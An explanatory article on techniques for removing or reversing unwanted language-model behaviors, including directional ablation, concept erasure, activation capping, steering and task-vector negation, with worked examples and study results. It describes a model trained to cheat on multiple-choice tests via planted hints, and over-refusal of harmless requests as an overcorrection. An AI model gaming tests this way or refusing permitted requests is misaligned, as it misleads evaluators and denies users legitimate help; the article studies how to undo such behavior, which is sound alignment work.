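# Removing an Unwanted Behavior from a Language Model versus Training Its Opposite

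## What separates removal from reversal

A developer can correct an unwanted behavior in an existing language model, such as flattery, abusive text or cheating on a test, by removing the behavior or by training the model toward its opposite. Removal means looking for whatever inside the model produces the behavior and deleting it. Reversal means pushing the model away from the behavior, often by training it on examples of what to do instead. The results can look identical from outside, since both methods stop the behavior, but they can be quite different inside the model and tend to go wrong in different ways.

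A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A chatbot produces all its output this way, including refusals and flattery, so any method of changing its behavior has to change these probabilities.

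The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set during training and then stay fixed from one conversation to the next. According to a course page from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, the model converts each token to a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the page's example. Each layer of the network adds something to that vector, and the last layer turns the result into probabilities for the next token. The vector at a given layer for a given token is called an activation and, unlike the weights, lasts only as long as the computation.

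Many traits and concepts vary, at least roughly, along a line through the space of activations. A direction is a unit vector *v* along such a line, and an activation *h*'s score on it is the dot product ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, which measures how far along the line *h* lies. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to find a direction, which is to take the average activation over text that shows the concept and subtract the average over text that does not.

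Some methods edit activations while the model runs. Others change the weights, commonly by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning a model to lose something usually requires two sets of data, a forget set with examples of what the model should lose and a retain set with examples of what it should keep. Without the retain set, training that ruined the whole model would count as a success. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) used toxic sentences as the forget set for abusive language and ordinary Wikipedia text as the retain set.

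Removal is an intervention meant to delete a behavior's cause without specifying what the model should do instead. A clear example is directional ablation, which deletes an activation's component along one direction. Reversal is an intervention that pushes the model away from a behavior or toward its opposite. One example is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Gradient ascent, which raises the model's prediction error on unwanted text, is also a form of reversal, although it doesn't specify a replacement behavior.

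The line between removal and reversal is not sharp. Atil and colleagues fine-tuned models with a penalty equal to the squared score of toxic text along a toxicity direction, summed over several layers. The penalty is smallest when the score is zero, so the method has the same goal as ablation. But it retrains the model to get there, and the training can use whatever weight changes are easiest to find.

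The labels also describe what a developer intends, which may not be what happens. Atil and colleagues cite earlier work on a model that DPO had made less toxic. The vectors that promote toxic text were still largely present after training, but many small changes elsewhere had altered the activations so that they bypassed the toxic regions. The main reason to distinguish removal from reversal is that a behavior can stop while its cause remains, as happened here.

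### A worked example

Suppose that prompts which trigger a behavior score 6 along a direction, ordinary prompts score 2, and the two kinds are equally common, so the average score is 4. (Real scores scatter around such values, but this example ignores the scatter.) Four simple interventions give four different results.

| Intervention | Triggering prompts | Ordinary prompts | Gap | Average squared movement |
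|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Projection to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Erasure to the mean | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Subtracting a constant 4 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 16 |
| Flipping around the mean | 2 | 6 | −4 | 16 |

Projection to zero and erasure to the mean both remove the gap between the two kinds of prompt, so later layers cannot use this direction to tell them apart. But projection moves the activations much further, and it gives every prompt a score that no prompt had before. Zero is just the origin of the coordinate system and need not correspond to "none of this behavior". Gaintseva and colleagues prove that projection to zero erases a concept with the least change to the activations when they have a mean of zero and equal, uncorrelated variation in every dimension. Here the mean is 4, so the proof does not apply. The general method, from *LEACE* (2023), leaves the mean unchanged.

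For some concepts, it is unclear what removal would mean, whatever number is chosen. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model behavior, applied erasure only to its dataset about diagnosing disease, where a symptom can be absent. It treats erasure as ill-defined for its other datasets, because concepts such as gender and occupation change from one value to another and have no absent state. A behavior like bluntness may well be of this kind, since it is hard to say what a reply with no degree of bluntness would be.

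The mean is not always the right neutral value. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in networks that classify small images, setting features to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. Image classifiers are very different from chatbots, but the result is enough to show that a neutral value should be found by experiment.

Subtracting a constant is the simplest form of steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations or subtracting one from them. In the example, it lowers the triggering prompts' score to 2, where ordinary prompts used to be. If a later layer produces the behavior only above a score of, say, 3, the behavior stops. But the gap between the two kinds of prompt is still 4, so the information that separates them is intact. The ordinary prompts, which needed no correction, have shifted by the same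 amount, to −2, a region the network may never have had to handle in training.

Flipping around the mean makes triggering prompts look ordinary and ordinary prompts look like triggers. Gaintseva and colleagues saw this in practice when they flipped "horse" to "motorcycle" in SDXL, an image generator. Prompts about horses produced motorcycles, as intended. But for prompts that already asked for a motorcycle, the score for how well the image matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9, while the match with "horse" rose from 51.8 to 68.3. A one-way mapping they designed to avoid this left the motorcycle score at 70.7.

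Erasing a behavior and reversing it are different strengths of the same intervention. In the notation of Gaintseva and colleagues, an intervention of strength β changes a score *x* in the example to 4 + (1 − β)(*x* − 4). At β = 1 both groups score 4, and at β = 2 they have swapped scores. At β = 3 the triggering prompts score 0 and the ordinary ones score 8, which is higher than the triggering prompts' original score of 6. Nothing in the formula limits the change to removing the behavior, so reversal can overshoot in a way that erasure cannot. Greater strength also doesn't always suppress the behavior more. When the same researchers used the plain method at strength 5 to steer Llama 2 7B, a chat model, from toxicity toward helpfulness, toxicity rose slightly, from 0.371 to 0.380, and a ten-point rating of how well the model handled unrelated concepts fell from 8.46 to 3.11.

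Activation capping avoids part of this by changing only scores outside a chosen range. With a ceiling of 3, the triggers' score of 6 would drop to 3, and the ordinary prompts' score of 2 would stay the same. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a floor instead, on a direction that separates a chatbot's default assistant character from other characters it can play. The method raised any score below the floor to the floor. The best version cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss on four capability benchmarks. Capping falls between removal and reversal because it moves out-of-range scores only as far as the limit.

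Someone still has to choose the limit, and that choice depends on the data used to set it. *The Assistant Axis* set its lower limit at the 25th percentile of scores over a large sample of responses. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that lower limits calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages, where the model's default activations can fall at a different point along the same direction.

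### Three kinds of damage and how to measure them

An intervention that stops the target behavior can still leave the model worse than before in three ways. The first is overcorrection, where the model begins to err in the opposite direction. For example, a model that used to comply with dangerous requests starts refusing harmless ones that resemble them, which is called over-refusal. The second is capability loss, where the model performs worse on tasks unrelated to the target behavior. The third is new behavior that nobody intended.

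Tests for overcorrection should pair situations where the old behavior is wrong with matching ones where its opposite is wrong. Jurafsky and Martin give their students a small exercise of this kind for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily. Students ask a model a question, then tell it confidently that its answer was wrong, "whether or not it was". A model that gives up correct answers is sycophantic, but a test that challenges only correct answers would miss the opposite fault of clinging to incorrect ones. For refusals, a set of harmful requests can be paired with harmless requests that models tend to refuse. *HeadEdit* (2026), a method that calibrates a model's behavior through its final layer without changing that layer, takes its examples of over-refusal from the benign prompts in one such collection, OR-Bench, keeping those the model naturally refused.

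*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) shows how badly a score on the target behavior alone can mislead. He, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by picking the wrong option named in a planted hint, then tried several ways of undoing it. They tested each question with and without the hint, and defined the cheating rate as the share of questions answered correctly without the hint on which adding it switched the answer to the planted option. Gradient ascent cut that rate from 71.9% to 0.6%, the lowest of any method they tried on this model, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly. Fine-tuning on sound worked answers left a higher cheating rate, 3.9%, but accuracy on the same questions was 45.6%, so it was plainly the better repair.

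Even this design can miss one form of overcorrection. The hints always pointed to a wrong option, so a model that had only learned never to choose the hinted option would pass. Detecting this would require some correct hints.

The standard test for capability loss is MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including medicine, law and mathematics. Developers compare the model's accuracy before and after the intervention. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25% and raw accuracy understates the damage. A fall from 65% to 45%, for example, is a loss of about a third of the model's raw accuracy but half of its accuracy above chance. Atil and colleagues correct for this by rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They then multiply the result by a score for successful forgetting, so a model reduced to guessing scores zero however much it has forgotten.

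Perplexity measures a more basic ability, how well the model predicts ordinary text. A model as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens has a perplexity of 10, and a rise after an intervention means worse prediction. *LEACE* used it to measure the damage from erasing a concept, a word's part of speech. In one of the models tested, prediction error (on a logarithmic scale) rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with *LEACE*'s own method and to 3.24 with a rival one. Erasing random information left it at 0.69, which indicates that the rise came from losing part-of-speech information and not from altering the activations as such. The gap between the two methods is damage that a better technique could avoid.

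MMLU and perplexity are poor at detecting new behavior, because a model can keep both scores and still acquire a strange habit that the tests don't cover. In *The Assistant Axis*, extreme steering away from the assistant character made two models write theatrical, mystical prose, which a multiple-choice test would not have detected.

A broad behavioral audit can find such side effects by comparing the model's free-form answers before and after the intervention over a wide range of prompts. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They give both versions of a model the same groups of related prompts, and a separate language model proposes a description of how the answers differ. Another model then has to use that description to tell which version wrote new, unlabeled answers.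 A description counts as a finding only if it passes this test after a statistical correction for the number of attempts.

Pope and colleagues ran the audit on a Llama 3 model after editing ten facts in it. A conventional benchmark of yes-or-no questions about the model's character showed almost no change. In the audit, though, the edited model often strayed from the prompt to the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR, and described entertainers as political figures. One edit concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so this was probably a side effect of the edits.

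They also audited a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They found nothing notable on prompts about values and personality. When asked to complete text about people and other named entities, the model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong, though the effect was mild. Such an audit can find only behavior that its prompts bring out, and it may miss rare failures because it looks at typical answers.

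A new behavior may be fairly easy to stop once someone has identified it. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studied cases in which fine-tuning a model to show one behavior also produced another that nobody had targeted. The researchers first trained the model against 1,000 examples of the unwanted behavior, using negative preference optimization (NPO), a variant of DPO that uses only the rejected answers. When they then fine-tuned it for the intended behavior, that behavior still appeared, and the unwanted one stayed at 0% in every case. But they had to know in advance which behavior to suppress.

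## Projecting a direction out of a model's activations

Directional ablation is the plainest form of removal, because it deletes something from the activations and puts nothing in its place. Suppose a chatbot replies to too many clear requests with a clarifying question. A developer who wants to remove the habit first collects some prompts that get a question and some that get an answer. The developer then records the activation at one layer just before each reply begins, and averages the activations within each group. If μ₁ is the average for prompts that get a question and μ₀ the average for the others, the direction *d* is the difference between them, scaled to a length of 1:

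*d* = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The ablation replaces each activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*

The formula multiplies *d* by the activation's score, *h*·*d*, and subtracts the result from *h*. If a toy model's activations have two coordinates, with *d* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (5, 5), the score is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. The formula then subtracts 7*d* = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of zero. Ablation would subtract nothing from an activation that already scores zero, whereas steering would subtract the same amount from every activation.

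Developers often apply the formula at every layer and every token, because a later layer could add the deleted component back after an edit at only one layer. Some evidence also suggests that later layers continue to use a direction through much of the network. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes an experiment that added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the vector's effect on the task unless it came late, around blocks 22–24 in a Qwen model and 18–25 in a Llama model. So the network had not quickly converted the vector into another signal that could produce the effect without it. A direction that arises naturally may behave differently.

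A developer can also build the projection into the weights. Each layer produces its output by multiplying some internal vector by an output matrix *M*. The edit replaces that matrix with

*M*′ = *M* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*M*)

The layer's output then has no component along *d*, because *d*ᵀ*M*′ = *d*ᵀ*M* − *d*ᵀ*M* = 0. The matrix that turns tokens into their first activations and any constants that the layers add need the same change. The activations, which are the sum of these contributions, then have no component along *d* either. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that editing the weights adds no computation when the model runs.

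### What a projection erases

Subtracting one average from another might look like a crude way to find a concept, since it ignores everything about the two groups except their means. But *LEACE* proves that for linear predictors the means are all that matters. A linear predictor multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight and adds up the results. If every class has the same average activation, no linear predictor of the class does better than one that ignores the activation, and if the averages differ, some linear predictor does. (The proof covers convex measures of error, which include the standard ones for training classifiers.)

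An equivalent condition uses covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. Let *X* be the activation and let *Z* equal 1 when the concept is present, which happens in a share *p* of cases, and 0 otherwise. Then

Cov(*X*, *Z*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The covariance Cov(*X*, *Z*) is zero exactly when the averages are equal. Multiplying the activations by a matrix *P* and adding a constant changes the covariance to *P* Cov(*X*, *Z*), so this edit erases the concept if and only if *P* maps the difference between the averages to zero.

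Many matrices do that, and ordinary projection is often not the least damaging. Suppose both coordinates of a toy activation have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the group averages differ only in the first coordinate. Ordinary projection turns (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (0, *x*₂), with an average squared movement of 1. But *x*₂ predicts much of *x*₁ and has the same average in both groups, so an edit can keep the predictable part of *x*₁ without keeping the concept. Turning (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (0.8*x*₂, *x*₂) does this, and reduces the average squared movement to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

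Both edits move each point along *d*. Ordinary projection stops on the line at a right angle to *d*, while the better edit stops on a slanted line that lies closer to the original points. This is an oblique projection. The condition for erasure fixes the direction that *P* must delete but leaves open where the points land, and *LEACE* uses that freedom to minimize the movement. Its general formula is

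*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*QW*(*x* − E[*X*])

Here *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *Q* projects onto the part that covaries with the concept, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the average E[*X*] first keeps the mean unchanged.

The choice of method can greatly affect how much a model loses. An older technique, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a classifier to detect the concept and deletes the dimensions that the classifier uses. *LEACE* reports that using this technique to erase parts of speech from a layer of BERT, an early language model, deleted 360 dimensions and still left a classifier able to do better than guessing. The paper's own method deleted 17. The two methods also gave different results for where in the network parts of speech matter most, with the largest effect at layer 6 for the older technique and at layer 11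 for the new one. A developer who relied on the older technique could easily have mistaken the damage from deleting unrelated information for the effect of removing the concept.

To edit every layer, the same team estimated each layer's projection only after applying all the earlier ones, because an edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next. Directional ablation skips this step and uses a single *d* found at one layer, on the assumption that it is good enough for the others.

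Two groups can have equal means and still be distinguishable. Suppose triggering prompts score −1 half the time and +1 the other half, while ordinary prompts always score 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear predictor can't use the score to tell them apart, but squaring the score separates them perfectly. The layers of a language model are nonlinear and could in principle separate the groups in a similar way. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can block every nonlinear predictor without severely damaging the activations, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form.

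An erasure that works for a fixed model may not hold up if someone retrains the later layers. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then tested a classifier that predicts each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 0.158. This is probably because the method equalizes the averages for men and women over all the biographies, not within each profession, so a new classifier can still use any remaining differences between, say, male and female nurses.

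### Setting a covariance to zero or reversing its sign

Gaintseva and colleagues use the same condition to put the difference between erasing a concept and switching it in exact terms. For an edit *f*, the two requirements are:

- Erasure: Cov(*f*(*X*), *Z*) = 0
- Switching: Cov(*f*(*X*), *Z*) = −Cov(*X*, *Z*)

In each case, the solution is the edit that meets the requirement with the smallest average squared movement. The two solutions are identical except that switching subtracts twice as much. An edit of strength β multiplies Cov(*X*, *Z*) by 1 − β, the same factor that scaled the gap between the two kinds of prompt in the earlier example.

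After erasure, a linear predictor can get no information about the concept from the activation. Switching changes what the later layers do with that information but leaves all of it available, so a linear predictor can recover the concept exactly as well as before by reversing its signs. This difference follows from the formula, and it matters to anyone who wants a model to stop using the information.

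Reversing a covariance also doesn't necessarily reverse a behavior. At strength 5, a symmetrical swap of toxicity and helpfulness multiplies the covariance by −4, yet in Llama 2 7B it lowered the toxicity score only from 0.371 to 0.346. The team's one-way method, MidSteer, requires Cov(*f*(*X*), *Z*₁) = Cov(*X*, *Z*₂), so the edited activations covary with the unwanted concept *Z*₁ as the original activations did with the desired concept *Z*₂. If *Z*₂ never varies, the right-hand side is zero and the method reduces to erasure. At strength 5, MidSteer lowered toxicity to 0.281, while helpfulness stayed at 0.117 and the ten-point rating for unrelated concepts barely changed, from 8.46 to 8.48. Both methods are forms of reversal, so the comparison doesn't settle whether erasure would have done as well.

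### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

The case for erasure is strongest when the opposite of a behavior is as bad as the behavior itself. For example, a model that favors one group of job applicants should make the same decision whichever group an applicant belongs to, rather than learn to favor the other group.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to decide from a résumé whether each candidate should get an interview. They gave the models the same résumés under names that signaled different races and genders, and measured the difference in interview rates. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

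In simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and racial gaps in the four open models they tested stayed below 2 percentage points. The gaps opened when the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from a public careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were leading commercial models at the time, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three for reasoning before the decision closed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to "only accept candidates in the top 10%". (For this last test the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

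Wherever a bias appeared, it favored Black over White candidates and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers removed the most obvious possible cause, the diversity language in Meta's description of its culture. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

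For the four open models, Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations. At each layer they computed a race direction and a gender direction from short scenarios written by a language model. They moved every activation's score on each direction to a target *b*, the midpoint between the averages of the two groups:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*d* − *b*)*d*

This is directional ablation with a target other than zero. Applying it at every token reduced the bias in the realistic settings to usually under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when names were removed and race could be inferred only from a college affiliation, such as membership of an alumni network at Morehouse College, which has a mostly Black student body. This is good evidence that the directions capture more than a list of names, because the scenarios used to derive them included no colleges or real résumés.

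The cost on MMLU varied a good deal between models:

| Model | Points lost on MMLU | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.71 | 7.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.11 | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.48 | 0.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.10 | 0.2% |

The loss for Gemma-3 12B is hard to call negligible. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

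The value the scores are set to also matters, not only the direction. In early trials, setting the scores to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be responsible. If so, the damage would come from moving the scores so far to reach zero, as in the earlier example with scores of 6 and 2.

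The edit does not quite meet *LEACE*'s condition. To limit the damage to Gemma-3, the researchers divided the difference of means by each coordinate's standard deviation before scaling it to a length of 1. The resulting direction differs from that of the true difference of means, so some linear information about race and gender probably remains. The decisions still became much less biased. A developer who cares about decisions may not need perfect erasure, but one who must guarantee that a model cannot infer race would need a stricter test than interview rates.

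The study was also limited to Black and White candidates and to men and women, and its prompts typically lacked the detailed job description that any real employer would supply. But it shows that removal worked where an instruction had failed. The instruction had to work in every new context, whereas the projection acted on a representation that was apparently much the same in all of them.

### Removing a habit of asking questions

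Race and gender are facts about the input, but Jalal-Kamali (August 2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tried directional ablation on something closer to a behavior, the habit of asking a clarifying question instead of answering. The study used 100 prompts that mildly conflict with values models commonly learn, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question. A panel of language models classified all the responses by majority vote.

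Jalal-Kamali split the prompts in half, estimated the direction on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. He took the direction from layer 40, at the last token before the reply, and projected it out of the activations at all 80 layers.

| Test half | No edit | Direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

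In the first half, 14 prompts stopped getting a clarifying question and 2 started getting one. In the second, 18 stopped and none started. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A regression with a penalty on large weights gave directions that separated the test prompts no better on average and were much less stable, with a cosine similarity of 0.29 between the halves. The simpler difference of means was the safer choice with only 50 examples to learn from.

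The random-direction control rules out that any projection would have the same effect, but it's weaker than it looks because a random projection removes very little of an activation. Activations in this model have 8,192 coordinates, and at layer 40 their median length was 12.1, so a random projection would typically remove a piece about 12.1/√8,192 ≈ 0.13 long. The fitted direction may well remove much more. A stricter control would remove equally large pieces along directions unrelated to asking questions. Still, the random projection was large enough to change the wording of most replies (42 of 50 in the first half and 44 of 50 in the second), while the number of clarifying questions hardly changed.

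The model still asked 14 clarifying questions after the ablation. Perhaps 50 examples were too few to estimate the direction accurately, or the direction that was right at layer 40 was slightly wrong at other layers. Some of the questions may also have had a different cause, since some of the prompts were ambiguous. Activations from a much smaller Llama model, which had written none of the replies, still predicted with 72% balanced accuracy which prompts would get a question.

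Steering along the same direction reduced clarifying questions more than projecting it out did. Subtracting 12 units of the direction at layer 40 lowered the rate of clarifying questions on one half of the prompts from 40% to 0%, and adding 12 units raised it to 86%. But a change of 12 units is about as long as the typical activation at that layer, and it applies to every prompt, including those where a clarifying question would be the best reply. The 0% rate could easily be overcorrection. Testing for that would require prompts that no sensible assistant could answer without asking for more information.

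### When later layers make up for a deletion

When researchers delete part of a language model, the output often changes less than expected because later parts make up some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer (which moves information between tokens) at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced for a different prompt. They then measured the logit of the model's top answer, its raw score before conversion to a probability. When they disabled a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

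Part of the recovery came from another attention layer that contributed more than usual, so the researchers named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads. The rest came from late layers that normally lower the top answer's score but now lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied smaller pieces, the individual attention heads that make up an attention layer, in several families of models and on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but deleting the head lowers that score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that such repair was common in later layers but incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, in which case the model predicted the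 correct token better without the head.

Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from backup parts. Before producing its prediction, a model divides the final activation by a measure of its length. Deleting a head's output usually shortens the activation, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Replacing a head's output with zeros distorted the length more than replacing it with an average did, which is another reason to be careful about using zero as a target.

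In a second mechanism, a later part of the model normally cancels some of an earlier part's effect. If the earlier part adds 1 to a token's score and the later part responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Deleting the earlier part also removes the later part's response, so the score falls by 0.3 rather than 1. The model appears to repair itself even though the later part still responds to its input in the same way as before.

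Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this second mechanism explains much more of self-repair than earlier researchers thought. They had four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the signal had its natural value, at 0 it was halfway between the values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and at −1 it had the counterpart's value. Within that range, the contribution *E* of a later part to the verdict followed roughly a straight line:

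*E* = *a* + γλ

Parts with a negative γ are counterweights. With *a* = 0.5 and γ = −2, for example, a part opposes the correct verdict by 1.5 in the normal model, but supports it by 0.5 when the signal is neutral and by 2.5 when the signal has reversed. Of 81 later parts that the neurons could influence, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. The measurements fit a line much better than they fit the flat stretch and sudden jump expected from a part that switches on only after damage. The evidence comes from a single task with a one-word answer, so the results may not hold for longer replies.

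The same analysis gives one reason a deletion can overshoot. Setting a neuron to zero means choosing a dose without knowing what it is. If the two kinds of prompt score 6 and 2, zero is a dose of −2 for the prompt that scored 6, which moves it further than a complete swap with its counterpart would. Setting both prompts to zero erases the difference between them, but it also makes both look like extreme cases of the second kind. Projecting a direction to zero can therefore act partly as a reversal. This could have happened in the clarifying-question experiment if zero lay beyond the average score of the prompts that got an answer. Projecting to the midpoint, as in the hiring study, avoids the problem for a typical pair.

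None of these self-repair experiments projected a direction out of the activations at every layer. Deleting a head removes what that head writes, but later parts can still write the same thing. Directional ablation at every layer removes the component along *d* whichever part wrote it, so later layers can't restore it, though they may still be able to produce the same behavior through the thousands of remaining dimensions. McGrath and colleagues left open whether features, as opposed to scores for the next token, also show a Hydra effect. Self-repair is therefore a good reason to measure behavior after an ablation, but it isn't evidence that an ablated behavior will come back. The 14 clarifying questions that survived could be explained equally well by self-repair or by a slightly wrong direction.

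A model can also recover partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B toward topics unrelated to the question, such as body positions when the question was about probability. In 3.8% of 4,877 answers, the model broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and made a better second attempt, even though the steering continued. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. The correction seems to be triggered largely by the text already in the answer, because the same model without steering also corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases when given an off-topic opening to continue. Ablation adds no off-topic signal, so it may not provoke a similar recovery, but a test that stops at the first few words of a reply could not detect one.

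## Subtracting a behavior from a model's weights

Another way to undo a behavior begins by making it worse. To make a model less toxic, for example, a developer fine-tunes a copy of it on toxic text, notes how far each weight moved, and then moves the original's weights the other way. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced this method and called the list of changes a task vector. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the copy's, the task vector τ and the edited weights θ′ are

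τ = θ₁ − θ₀

θ′ = θ₀ − λτ

The multiple λ sets the strength of the edit. If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.56 in the copy, setting λ = 0.5 subtracts half the difference from the original weight, giving 0.47. The subtraction itself needs no training.

The two models must have the same architecture, because the formula subtracts weight by weight. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) avoids this limit for image classifiers by transferring a task's effect on the model's outputs rather than on its weights. Negating a task learned by a different model lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on that task and by 4.5 points on a control task.

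### How the multiple decides between removal and reversal

Subtraction can remove an unwanted behavior exactly if the model learned it in one known fine-tuning run and the developer kept the weights from before that run. The run's task vector is the weights after the run minus the weights before it, so subtracting the vector once restores the earlier model, which also removes anything useful the model learned in the run. Subtracting half the vector leaves some of the behavior. Subtracting it twice goes past removal to reversal, moving the weights as far beyond their starting point as the run had moved them in the opposite direction.

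Usually, though, the model learned the behavior along with everything else, and no earlier version without it exists. Suppose a single number measured how strongly the weights promote the behavior, with 0 for not at all. If the original scores 2 and the fine-tuned copy scores 5, subtracting λ times the difference gives an edited model that scores 2 − 3λ. A λ of 2/3 removes the behavior, and a λ of 1 overshoots to −1. Nobody can measure such a number in a real model, so developers have to find λ by trial and error.

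The length of a task vector depends on how much the copy had to learn, not on how much of the behavior the original already has. If the original scores 5 and fine-tuning raises the copy only to 5.5, subtracting the whole vector lowers the score only to 4.5. Ilharco and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers, where subtraction worked least well on tasks that fine-tuning had barely improved. Subtraction therefore suits a behavior that a model shows occasionally better than one it shows nearly always.

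*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a variant that explicitly reverses a behavior, and applies it to sycophancy, among other things. The method fine-tunes one copy of the model to show the desired behavior and another to show its opposite, then uses the difference between their weights as the direction of the edit. Changes common to both copies, such as adapting to the format of the training examples, should largely cancel.

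### The GPT-2 toxicity comparison

The 2022 experiments compared three methods on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. The first was negating a task vector, which Ilharco and colleagues made by fine-tuning on online comments that scored above 0.8 on a toxicity scale. The other two were gradient ascent and ordinary fine-tuning on comments that scored below 0.2. A classifier then rated the toxicity of 1,000 outputs from each model, all continuing the phrase "I don't care if this is controversial". The researchers used perplexity on Wikipedia text to measure the damage to each model.

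| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Copy fine-tuned on toxic text | 57% | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic text | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of equal size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Negated task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model's ability to predict text, so its 0% toxicity is worthless. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 50,000. The model's perplexity was above 10¹⁰, which means it assigned almost no probability to ordinary words.

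Negation produced 8 toxic outputs in 1,000 and training on non-toxic text produced 18, a difference only just large enough to be hard to attribute to chance. The setup also favored negation, because the researchers tried multiples from 0 to 1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. This rule ensured that the rise to 16.9 would be small. They could have scaled back the other two methods too, by moving only part of the distance from the original weights to the trained ones. When they did this with gradient ascent on image tasks, it gave a better trade-off between forgetting and damage than negation did. Much of gradient ascent's poor result therefore came from how far the training moved the weights, as well as the direction.

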